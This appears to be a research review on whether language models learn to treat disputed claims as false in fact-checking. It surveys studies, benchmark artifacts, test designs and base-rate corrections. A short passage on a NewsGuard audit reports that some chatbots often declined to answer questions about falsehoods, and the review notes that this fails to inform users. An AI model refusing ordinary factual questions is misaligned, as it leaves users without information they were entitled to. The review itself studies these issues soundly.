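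That is a sound prediction about published fact-checks, but it becomes form (a) of the "contested means false" rule if the model applies it whenever a user asks about a claim in similar words. Devasier suggests that the masked diffusion model's prior toward "False" probably came from pretraining, but did not test this. The evidence for the explanation is mostly indirect and comes from experiments on whether models learn such regularities.

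### Inferring truth from the type of author

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how a model could tell truth from falsehood when nobody labels its training text. It proposes that writers who are usually right have features in common, such as a formal style. A model that recognises this type of writer, which the paper calls a "persona", can predict whether the next statement will be true, even on an unfamiliar subject.

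Researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The probe used only the activity produced by the question, before Alpaca had answered, and reached an F1 of about 65 percent, which was better than guessing. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca on some of the questions and had people rate its answers to others.

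| Fine-tuning | Truthful answers, TruthfulQA | Truthful answers, a second set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untrue answers | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The questions were factually unrelated, so Alpaca could not have improved by learning relevant facts. But Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the correct answer. A model could have improved by learning to deny whatever the question suggests, which is close to the "contested means false" rule. They used the second set of questions to guard against this kind of shortcut. On that set, the gain from true answers was only about five points, with a margin of error of more than ten. The experiment shows that a little fine-tuning can change answers across many topics, but it is less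 clear that Alpaca learned truthfulness rather than denial.

In another experiment, they trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to invented authors. Some authors usually gave each symbol its correct meaning, and others usually gave it a wrong one. When some authors were reliable across all the symbols, the models extended each author's reliability or unreliability to symbols that author had never used. When each author was right about different symbols, no clear pattern emerged. Probes could recover both the right and the wrong answer from the models' internal activity, so the models seem to have computed both and produced the one that fit the author.

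Joshi and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that verdicts on fact-checking sites could help a model sort true text from false. But fact-checks are awkward for a model that judges text by its author. In a fact-check, a reliable author quotes an unreliable one, so the model has to keep track of who is asserting each claim.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why tracking truth would help a model predict text. Annotators had marked 2.1 percent of the event mentions in a collection of news articles as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were scattered at random. If one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false therefore rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 percent, so a model that tracks the first can better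 predict the second.

These labels normally record whether the article presents an event as having happened. The clustering therefore probably comes from articles that deny several events, rather than articles that make several errors. This fits the pretraining explanation, because a page that refutes one claim often refutes others.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on artificial data in which true statements appeared with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The models first memorised individual facts and only later began to separate true statements from false ones internally. Here, "true" means the answer that appears most often in the training data. A model that learned truth this way could class a correct minority view, such as airborne transmission of COVID-19 in early 2020, as false.

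### Learning which sources to believe

A model can also learn to absorb more from some sources than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available language model, on sentences that gave famous people made-up names, such as one stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Each sentence began with one of two source tags, which were random strings of letters. Separate questions and answers revealed who each name really referred to. Sentences with one tag always agreed with those answers, and sentences with the other always contradicted them.

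The researchers then trained the model on new names, this time without any questions and answers. The model learned more from sentences with the reliable tag, although nothing in the new data showed that those sentences were correct. It had learned to favor that source through ordinary training on text.

The result of a further test looks much like shortcut learning. The researchers made the tags right only 95 percent of the time, so some sentences tagged reliable were wrong and some tagged unreliable were correct. The model absorbed the wrong sentences tagged reliable more than the correct ones tagged unreliable. The tag, which was usually right, had outweighed the evidence about the particular name. Similarly, the fact that a claim was checked might influence a model more than the evidence for the claim does.

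However, these were toy data, and one result does not fit. When asked directly who a name referred to, the model did better on sentences with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

A later experiment with more realistic text found that how credible a source appeared made little difference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that asserted a false fact, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no identifiable source, and the model learned the false fact equally well from each version. How consistent the documents were and how clearly they stated the fact mattered much more.

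The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' training data repeatedly contradicted one source, while Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no such pattern. Web text falls in between, because fact-checkers often contradict some sources but never contradict most.

### When repetition makes a debunked claim stick

Pretraining on fact-checks could also have the opposite effect. A fact-check repeats the claim it refutes, often in the headline, the summary and several quotations, so a model might learn the claim without learning that it is false.

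Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a hint of this when they replaced their random tags with "is" and "is not". On questions about who a name referred to, the model had learned more from the "is" sentences, as it should, but on questions about details such as the country where the person had lived, it had learned no more from "is" than from "is not". A sentence stating that "xyz" is *not* Cleopatra seems to have linked the name to Cleopatra's life anyway.

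The type of denial may matter. A user of the online forum LessWrong, gabeorosan, fine-tuned models on false documents that carried different warnings. Simply stating that the document was false had little effect. Attributing it to a known fiction writer, or having a credible expert deny it, significantly reduced how far the model accepted the false facts. These informal experiments suggest that just labeling an article "false" may protect a model less than explaining in the article who rejects the claim.

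Models can also react too weakly to warnings in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers told two models that a predictor had chosen a particular answer to an exam question and that its predictions were right 0 percent of the time. Both models still moved toward that answer. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise two sources and ignore the unreliable one. With one pair of sources, the unreliable one still influenced 24 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries and 43 percent of Llama 3.3 70B's. A model that followed the "contested means false" rule would instead react too strongly to such warnings.

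Both mistakes could occur in the same model, depending on the task. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law, when it follows an inverse square law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but rejected it when they asked what was wrong with a text that stated it. Their request implied that the text contained an error, so this is not a clean test of form (a). Still, a model might repeat a debunked rumour while drafting an article and reject a true claim when someone asks it for a fact-check.

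### How post-training can reverse a cue

Post-training could strengthen or weaken whatever a model learned from web text. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes making 5 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning data labelled falsehoods, each with a correction, so that models learn to reject misinformation. Such training could also teach a model to reject anything that resembles misinformation, unless the true examples look equally doubtful.

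The most detailed evidence on how post-training changes fact-checking concerns the person making the claim. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) gave language models PolitiFact claims presented as social media posts, each with a randomised profile of the poster. They measured how the probability a model gave to "False" differed between posters with lower-status jobs, such as line cook, and those with higher-status jobs, such as accountant. They did this before and after post-training for six model families. The profiles also included irrelevant details, such as star signs and favourite colours, to measure how much training changes a model's responses to details that shouldn't matter.

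Only two of the six models became detectably more suspicious of lower-status posters, by less than one percentage point. Both used a published training recipe called Tülu-3. Meta's own assistant started from the same pretrained model as one of the two and showed no such change, so the recipe is a more likely cause than the pretraining. The estimates for the other three families were also slightly positive but too uncertain to show an effect, and one of those families failed a validity check.

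AlDahoul and Zaki then examined one of the affected models, OLMo-2 32B, in more detail:

- They took 400 claims and changed only the poster's job. The average difference in the model's internal activity between lower-status and higher-status jobs gave them a "status direction".
- They added this direction to the model's activity while it judged other claims. That moved its answers by about as much as changing the job did, so this single direction could account for the effect.
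- They repeated the test on 400 new claims at each stage of training. In the pretrained model, the direction for lower-status jobs pushed answers slightly toward "true". After supervised fine-tuning, it pushed them toward "false".

Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage of training, so the model already represented the job before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed how the job affected the model's verdict. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 fine-tuning conversations but could not find a particular source of the change.

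None of the seven commercial models tested in October 2026, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, was more suspicious of posters with lower-status jobs. All seven became more doubtful when the profile showed that fact-checkers had rated two of the poster's earlier posts false. For the six models that gave ratings, the increase was between 1.3 and 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That can be a reasonable use of someone's record, but it means one verdict can affect how a model judges the same person's next claim. Models can also lean toward "false" without any bias about jobs, since GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called roughly 70 percent of the true claims false when they saw no profile.

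AlDahoul and Zaki's experiment varied who posted a claim, but not whether people disputed it. Their results show only that fine-tuning can reverse the effect of a cue the model already recognised, and that some fine-tuning recipes do this and others don't.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether people or AI had written various German texts, and sometimes told them what share was AI-written. Pretrained models adjusted their answers too little for this information, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. If the same happened when models judged whether claims were true, a post-trained model that treated a fact-check request as a sign that the claim was false might give that sign too much weight.

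Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it began to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. The labels were correct, but they came from a narrow set of examples and taught the model a cue that misled it on other kinds of text. Verdicts on claims that fact-checkers chose might do the same. But post-training can also help. When Laubrock asked whether statements containing "not" were true, several pretrained models answered poorly even though probes could read the right answer from their internal activity, and post-training fixed this.

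### Whether "disputed" and "false" are separate inside a model

AlDahoul and Zaki's method could be adapted to test the "contested means false" rule directly. The test would need statements in which truth and dispute vary independently:

| | Disputed | Undisputed |
|---|---|---|
| True | Human activity is warming the climate. | Copper conducts electricity. |
| False | 5G causes COVID-19. | Copper is a gas at room temperature. |

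Researchers could find a "false" direction in the model's activations by comparing true and false statements that nobody disputes. They could find a "disputed" direction by changing only a sentence about how a claim was received, for example from "many readers have shared this post" to "many readers have questioned this post". Then they could add the "disputed" direction while the model judged undisputed true claims. If its answers moved toward "false" more than they did with random directions of the same size, the model would be treating dispute as a sign of falsehood. Repeating the test before and after each stage of training would show at which stage this began.

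A model could reasonably lean somewhat toward "false" when a claim is disputed, because a dispute can be evidence against the claim. A stricter test would also put conclusive proof of the claim in the prompt. A model that weighed the evidence should then barely react to the dispute.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close to such a test. It trains probes to classify statements as true, false or neither. But "neither" there means that the model has too little support for both the statement and its opposite, not that the statement is disputed. A model can have ample support for the statement that human activity is warming the climate and also have been trained on a lot of text that disputes it.

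Such an experiment would have to allow for the weaknesses of probes. A "false" probe trained on fact-checks would probably pick up dispute as well, since most of the disputed claims there are false. Familiarity could also interfere. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes on statements that look less and less like pretraining text, and concludes that models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to it. The disputed and undisputed statements would therefore need to be equally familiar to the model. Otherwise, a famous rumour and an invented error about copper might differ mainly in how often they appeared in the training data.

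## How to test for the shortcut

A test for the "contested means false" rule needs many true claims, with errors on them counted separately. It also needs comparisons that change one cue while keeping the facts the same.

### Why accuracy hides the lean

In AVeriTeC's test set of 1,000 claims, 62 percent are labeled "refuted" and 25.5 percent "supported". Schlichtkrull and colleagues attribute this imbalance to journalists' habit of picking false or misleading claims. They could not easily fix it by adding true claims, because they had already taken every claim from the period they covered that ClaimReview data marked as true or something similar.

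The official scoring partly guards against this shortcut. A system gets credit for a verdict only if the evidence it found is close enough to the annotators' evidence, so a system that answered "refuted" without searching would score nothing. But a system that found good evidence and answered "refuted" regardless of what it showed would still get credit for every refuted claim.

Plain accuracy has no such safeguard. Of the 100 AVeriTeC claims Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 were refuted, 21 were supported, seven lacked enough evidence and six had conflicting evidence. Always answering "refuted" would score 66 percent on this sample, one point more than their fact-checking system scored.

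Accuracy can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A labels 95 percent of false claims "false", but also 40 percent of true ones. System B labels 85 percent of false claims "false" and only 10 percent of true ones. If 92 percent of the claims are false, as in a typical archive, A is 92.2 percent accurate and B is 85.4 percent accurate. If half are false, A's accuracy falls to 77.5 percent and B's rises to 87.5. A does 10 points better than B on false claims and 30 points worse on true ones, so its accuracy is higher only when false claims outnumber true ones by more than three to one.

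### Scores that separate skill from lean

Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracies on each class. It is 77.5 percent for A and 87.5 percent for B, whatever the mix of claims. A system that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent with two classes and 25 percent with four. On the AVeriTeC sample, Pavlíček and colleagues' system had a balanced accuracy of 57.6 percent, so by this measure it did much better than a constant answer, even though its plain accuracy was lower.

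The weakness of balanced accuracy is that each claim in a rare class counts for a lot. On this sample, a correct answer adds about four points to balanced accuracy if the claim has conflicting evidence, but about 0.4 if the claim is refuted.

Macro F1, the measure that Gupta and Srikumar used for X-FACT, is a common alternative. Its score for each rating, before averaging, is

2 × correct uses of the rating / (all uses of the rating + all claims that deserve it).

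Unlike balanced accuracy, macro F1 depends on the mix of true and false claims. In the archive with 92 percent false claims, A scores 75.5 and B scores 70.6. Out of 1,000 claims there, B labels 72 true claims correctly but also labels 138 false ones as true, which lowers its F1 score for "true".

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, gives separate numbers for skill and lean. Let *H* be the share of false claims that a system calls false (its hits) and *F* the share of true claims that it calls false (its false alarms). *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

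*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.975) is 1.96. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the system tells false claims from true ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily it answers "false", and a negative value means it leans toward that answer. For A, *z*(0.95) is 1.645 and *z*(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a *d′* of 1.90 and a *c* of −0.70.

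| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 92% of claims false | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy, half of claims false | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Macro F1, 92% of claims false | 75.5 | 70.6 |
| Macro F1, half of claims false | 76.8 | 87.5 |
| Balanced accuracy, any mix | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.90 | 2.32 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.70 | 0.12 |

B is the better judge, and A scores higher on the archive only because of its threshold. If B's threshold were adjusted to give it the same bias as A, the theory predicts that B would flag about 97 percent of false claims and 32 percent of true ones, which is better than A on both measures.

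A lean can be justified, because the best criterion depends on the mix of claims and how serious each error is, much as in Elkan's rule. If both errors are equally serious, A's criterion is ideal when 79 percent of the claims are false, and B's when 43 percent are. The criterion therefore roughly indicates the base rate that would justify a system's behaviour.

These formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of claims. The formulas also assume that the evidence is equally spread out for true and false claims. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a related assumption on three small language models, using the models' confidence to separate their right answers to factual questions from their wrong ones. The spreads were unequal in every condition.

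In such cases, different measures of sensitivity can disagree. At one setting, a Mistral model scored higher than a Llama model on a version of *d′* adjusted for unequal spread (1.97 to 1.39) but lower on AUC (0.713 to 0.773), although Cacioli cautions that the Mistral estimate of *d′* was unstable. For fact-checking, AUC would be the chance that a model gives a random false claim a higher probability of being false than a random true one. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold or the mix of true and false claims, a good test should collect probabilities as well as verdicts and report AUC alongside *d′*.

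Researchers should report how many true claims a model confirmed, rejected and left undecided by answering "not enough evidence", and the same for false claims. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which asked people whether they were talking to a human or an AI, left "not sure" answers out of its hit and false-alarm rates. Leaving undecided answers out of fact-checking results would hide how often a model fails to confirm true claims because it withholds a verdict, as GPT-5.2 probably did on VERITAS.

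### Audits built only from false claims

Many public tests of chatbots include no true claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies. They wrote two questions about each narrative, a neutral one such as "did this happen?" and one that assumed the narrative was true. They put the questions to six chatbots with internet access, which debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average.

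A program that denied everything would have scored 100 percent, because the test contained only false claims. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* states that "a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion." Without true claims there is no false-alarm rate, so nobody can calculate *d′* or *c*. If one chatbot debunks more narratives than another, it may be better informed or just more inclined to call any claim false.

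Such audits can still show whether particular falsehoods get through and how. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. NPR also found that, compared with ordinary search results, chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often and the AI summaries above search results did so more often. But each chatbot was asked only 30 questions, and a score of 23 has a 95 percent interval of about 59 to 88 percent, so small differences between products may be due to chance.

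The scoring rules also affect the results. NPR counted a response as a debunk only if it challenged the narrative at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. In a separate NewsGuard audit, seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for ten Western ones (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, which fails to inform users but is different from endorsing a falsehood.

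These audits could easily add true claims. One of NPR's false narratives was that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. A question about whether Russia had damaged the monastery would cover the same event and could be checked against the same sources, but a chatbot that denied every claim would get it wrong.

Full Fact (2026) also tested chatbots on false claims and fake content, but asked about them both before and after publishing its own articles. Several chatbots gave misinformation both times. Asking twice is useful because a chatbot that answers correctly only after the article appears may be repeating the published verdict. The test would be more useful if it also included true claims.

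Full Fact has since started a broader benchmark. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive topics. The weaknesses included giving outdated information and presenting rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

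A chatbot could not do well on these questions by denying everything, since many of them ask for information rather than a verdict. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* also defines consistency to include giving the same answer when someone asks in a different way, which is close to a test of form (a), where the request itself is the cue. But 22 questions without matched true and false claims cannot measure a lean toward "false". The benchmark is better suited to checking whether a chatbot gives reliable information from day to day.

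### Why TruthfulQA can reward denial

Joshi and colleagues noted that "no" is often the correct answer to the questions in TruthfulQA, which cover popular misconceptions. A habit of denial can therefore raise a model's score, so the test may not reveal that habit.

The original multiple-choice version had a broader problem. According to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed in 2025 that simple rules about the answers worked well. The rules included picking the odd one out and eliminating answers that meant the same thing, since only one answer could be correct. With these rules, even a small classifier that never saw the questions came close to the best models' accuracy.

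In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Where possible, they chose incorrect answers that resembled the correct ones in format and length. They also noted that their tests in 2021 and 2022 had not found models exploiting such rules to a significant extent.

The new version still contains clues to which answers are correct. Namjoo and colleagues gave a simple classifier six features of each answer: whether it opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how much it hedged, its length in words, its average word length and how varied its vocabulary was. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated correct from incorrect answers 68.9 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Leaving out the number of negations lowered this to 62.5 percent, the largest drop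 from removing any one feature.

The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25 percent of the correct answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the incorrect ones. Someone who picked the answer that opened with a negation, and guessed when both or neither did, would be right almost 60 percent of the time. A high score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model knows the facts or has learned to favor negations.

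Namjoo and colleagues also wrote 131 new questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answers contained the negations, hedges and extra words. The six-feature classifier got every one wrong. A classifier built on the internal representations of Llama 3.2 3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7 percent right. Training it instead on 476 pairs chosen to reduce the clues raised this to 45 percent. Five of the nine classifiers of this kind improved significantly on the reversed questions, but none did on questions written without regard to the clues. All of these classifiers were trained on the dataset, so the results do not show that chatbots use the same clues when they answer questions.

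### Changing one cue at a time

Balanced scores can show that a model leans toward "false", but not why. Finding the cause requires altering one possible cue and checking whether the verdict changes.

| What the test changes | Form of the "contested means false" rule it targets |
|---|---|
| The evidence, while the claim stays the same | (b) Wording, topic or speaker |
| The key fact in a debunked claim, so that it becomes true | (c) Resemblance to a debunked claim |
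| Whether people dispute a true claim | (b) or (c) |
| A fact-check request or a plain question | (a) The request |
| A sentence saying that people dispute the claim | (d) A dispute in the evidence |
| The mix of claims, with calibration measured for each verdict | Any form; measures the overall lean |
| The age of the claim | Helps separate (c) from the others |

Researchers can replace the evidence with a passage that supports the opposite verdict. A model that uses evidence should then change its answer. If it doesn't, it may be relying on the claim's wording or, as with the FEVER pairs, on remembered facts that the new passage contradicts. Claims about obscure or very recent events make it harder for a model to rely on memory. If researchers remove the evidence instead, they must allow the answer "not enough evidence", or they will force the model to guess.

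Researchers can pair each false claim with a corrected version and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both claims right, so that always answering "false" scores zero. If errors on the two claims were unrelated, system A would get 57 percent of the pairs right and system B 76.5 percent. But the rewriting may leave clues to which claim is false. In HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and made-up answers, the made-up ones average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Running the six-feature classifier on the pairs would catch clues like this, though Namjoo and colleagues warn that a result near chance does not rule out others.

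One test compares how a model judges disputed and undisputed true claims, which must be equally obscure. Otherwise the model might reject a disputed claim only because it has learned less about that claim. Researchers could match claims by topic, date and amount of news coverage, then ask the model a neutral question about the underlying fact, such as how a disease spreads. If it answers correctly but rejects the disputed claim, missing information is an unlikely explanation. Disputed claims may also have more complicated evidence, so the test should use disputes that later evidence has clearly settled.

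One test changes the request but keeps the claim the same. The model sees the claim once after "Fact-check this" and once in a plain question, such as "Did the council debate a ban?" The comparison must include true claims. A fact-check request might reasonably call for a stricter standard, such as rejecting a claim that omits important context, so both versions need the same definition of "true" and the same possible answers.

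One test adds a sentence to a retrieved passage saying either that many readers have questioned the claim or that many have shared it, while all the other evidence stays the same. As in the earlier test of a model's internal activity, the model's verdict can reasonably move slightly toward "false" when the evidence is thin, but it should barely move when the evidence proves the claim. Putting the sentence in a retrieved passage rather than the user's message makes it less likely that the model is just agreeing with the user.

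Another test is to measure calibration separately for each verdict. In the archive, where 92 percent of claims are false, system A's "false" verdicts are right 96 percent of the time and its "true" verdicts 51 percent. On a set where half the claims are false, the figures are 70 and 92 percent. If A reported 96 percent confidence in every "false" verdict, those verdicts would look well calibrated in the archive but badly overconfident on the balanced set. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about programs that detect AI-written essays. A detector calibrated on an equal mix of human and AI texts can give the wrong probabilities in a class where AI essays are rare. Calibration results are therefore informative only for a stated mix of claims, and they cannot identify which cue caused a system to favor one verdict.

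One test uses claims newer than the model's training data, since the model cannot have memorized fact-checks of them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues split AVeriTeC by date partly for this reason, but its test claims end in December 2021, so the split no longer prevents current models from relying on memorized fact-checks. Missing knowledge about new claims can also make a model lean toward "false". Supplying evidence that settles each claim reduces that problem, but letting the model search for evidence may retrieve the published fact-check.

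### A complete experiment

One experiment could test all four forms of the rule on the same model. It would use 600 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false one.

| Pairs | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| 200 recent rumours, debunked after the model's training data ended | Corrected version | Original |
| 200 ordinary news statements that nobody disputed, matched to the recent rumours by topic, week and amount of coverage | Original | Altered version |
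| 200 old rumours, debunked at least a year before the training data ended | Corrected version | Original |

A language model other than the one under test would rewrite all 1,200 claims in the same plain style, including the originals, so that signs of rewriting could not reveal the verdict. Each claim would come with two short passages that settle it without quoting a fact-checker's verdict or using words such as "hoax". Two people who did not know which group a claim came from would check it against the passages, and the researchers would drop any pair on which the two checkers disagreed. Rothermel and colleagues discarded 23.1 percent of their corrected claims, so it would be prudent to start with about 800 pairs. No two pairs should concern the same event, because errors on related claims tend to occur together.

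The model would judge each claim in eight versions, which combine three choices:

- The request is either to fact-check the claim or to answer a plain question about it.
- A retrieved passage reports either that many readers have questioned the claim or that many have shared it.
- The two passages that settle the claim are either present or absent.

Without a search tool, the model would answer "true", "false" or "not enough evidence" and give a probability that the claim is false. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, would stay fixed because Cacioli found that changing it altered both sensitivity and the criterion. The possible answers would appear in reverse order for half of the pairs. Laubrock used the same reversal to shift models' bias, which should leave their sensitivity unchanged.

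Three more prompts per claim would serve as controls. One would repeat an earlier prompt exactly, to measure random variation. The other two would leave out the passages that settle the claim and state that half of the claims in the test are true. One of these would use the fact-check request and the other the plain question. If the request changes the model's answers without that statement but not with it, the request probably works by changing how common the model expects false claims to be. With these controls, the experiment would need 13,200 answers from each model.

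The researchers should also run two simple programs through the same analysis. One always answers "false" and should get a *d′* of zero and a strongly negative *c*. The other answers "false" whenever a passage reports that readers have questioned the claim and should show a very large effect of dispute. If the analysis misses either pattern, its results for language models cannot be trusted.

The main comparison would use the 400 true claims from the two recent groups, with the fact-check request and the evidence that settles each claim present. It would measure how many more of these claims the model calls false when readers have questioned the claim than when they have shared it. Some of any difference could be random variation. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent a model the same 293 requests twice, 20 verdicts changed, 11 of them from right to wrong or the reverse.

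Suppose, then, that 2 percent of the answers switch to "false" by chance and 2 percent switch away from it, while the dispute causes a further 5 percent to switch to "false". McNemar's test, which compares the number of switches in each direction, would need about

[1.96 √(*p* + *q*) + 1.28 √(*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²)]² / (*p* − *q*)²

true claims to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. Here *p* is the share that switches to "false" (0.07) and *q* the share that switches away (0.02), which gives about 375. With only 100 true claims, the expected result would be seven switches against two, a split that chance alone could easily produce.

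Estimates of *d′* also need large samples. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested models on 66 real photographs and up to 132 generated ones. The 95 percent interval for one OpenAI model's *d′* ran from 2.65 to 3.75, so wide that a substantial difference between two systems could go undetected.

Four comparisons on the true claims would correspond to the four forms:

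| The model calls more true claims false when... | Form |
|---|---|
| the prompt asks for a fact-check instead of asking a plain question | (a) |
| the claim is a corrected recent rumour instead of an ordinary news statement | (b) |
| the claim is a corrected old rumour instead of a corrected recent one | (c) |
| readers have questioned the claim instead of sharing it, and the evidence proves it true | (d) |

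Researchers need the false claims to interpret these results. If a cue makes the model reject more true and false claims alike, *c* should fall while *d′* stays about the same, which indicates a lean toward "false". If *d′* rises, the cue has also helped the model tell true claims from false ones. The researchers should choose the main comparison in advance and apply a stricter significance level to the other three, because four tests are more likely than one to produce a positive result by chance.

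Comparisons between groups of claims are less sensitive than those that use the same claim twice. With 200 true claims in each group, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrong rejections from 10 to 20 percent. Detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent would take about 680 claims in each group. The test of form (c) could also miss a real effect, because the model may have learned more about old rumours and so make fewer mistakes on them.

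If a strong model judges nearly every claim correctly when it has the settling evidence, that would be good evidence against form (d) in that setting, but the model could still rely on disputes when the evidence is weaker. Researchers could check this with the versions that leave out the settling passages, though some extra doubt about a disputed claim is reasonable there. They could also add passages that make each claim likely without proving it, to help find the point at which a dispute starts to outweigh the evidence.

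## Correcting a model that has learned the shortcut

The simplest way to correct a model that expects too many claims to be false is to adjust its answers without changing the model. Developers can also change the training data, the training objective or how they use a finished model.

### Dividing the odds by the selection ratio

Correcting an answer means dividing the model's odds that the claim is false by the selection ratio. If the ratio is 10 and the model gives a claim an 81 percent chance of being false, the odds are 4.3 to 1. Dividing by 10 gives odds of 0.43 to 1, or a 30 percent chance, which was the claim's actual chance of being false in the earlier example. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of verdicts. It multiplies each verdict's probability by that verdict's share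 of claims in the new setting, divides by its share in the training data, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

This correction multiplies every claim's odds by the same factor, so it cannot repair a bad ranking. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the original odds also stays the same size in log-odds, but can grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose a model overreacts to a word and doubles the odds that a claim is false, raising the probability from 81 percent to 90. After the correction, the probability is 46 percent instead of 30.

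A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows the ratio. The rough figures calculated earlier for professional fact-checkers ranged from about 5 to 95. Dividing the odds by 5 lowers 81 percent to 46 percent, while dividing them by 95 lowers it to 4 percent.

### Estimating the base rate without labels

The ratio follows from the odds of falsity in the archive and in the new setting. A developer knows the first and can sometimes estimate the second from unlabelled claims. One method uses the system's error rates. If *H* and *F* are again the shares of false and true claims that it calls false, and *b* is the unknown base rate, then

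share of new claims called false = *H* × *b* + *F* × (1 − *b*)

*b* = (share called false − *F*) / (*H* − *F*).

System A from the previous section labels 95 percent of false claims and 40 percent of true ones as false. If it labels 51 percent of new claims as false, the base rate of false claims is (0.51 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 20 percent. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same correction to posts labelled by a language model, and gives a formula for when the raw count is too high. System A's raw count is too high whenever fewer than 89 percent of the claims are false.

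Lipton and colleagues proved that this kind of estimate approaches the right answer as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated. Their proof assumes that true claims look the same in both settings, and that false claims do too. The training data must also include every verdict that occurs in the new setting, and *H* and *F* must differ. They are equal for a system that always answers "false", so its answers give no information, and a small gap between them makes the estimate unstable. An impossible result can be a sign that one of these conditions has failed. For example, the formula would give a negative base rate if system A called only 35 percent of new claims false.

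Saerens and colleagues' own method uses the model's probabilities instead of its verdicts. It is a form of expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct every new claim's probability using the current estimate of the base rate, starting with the archive's.
2. Average the corrected probabilities and use the result as the next estimate.

With system A, the same new claims, and an archive in which 92 percent of claims are false, the estimate falls from 92 percent to 73, then 53, then 41, and eventually settles at 20 percent.

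Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two classes. When one class made up only 10 percent of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7 percent and the error-rate method at 18.1 percent. Correcting the network's outputs with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 percent, close to the 94 percent they got using the true share.

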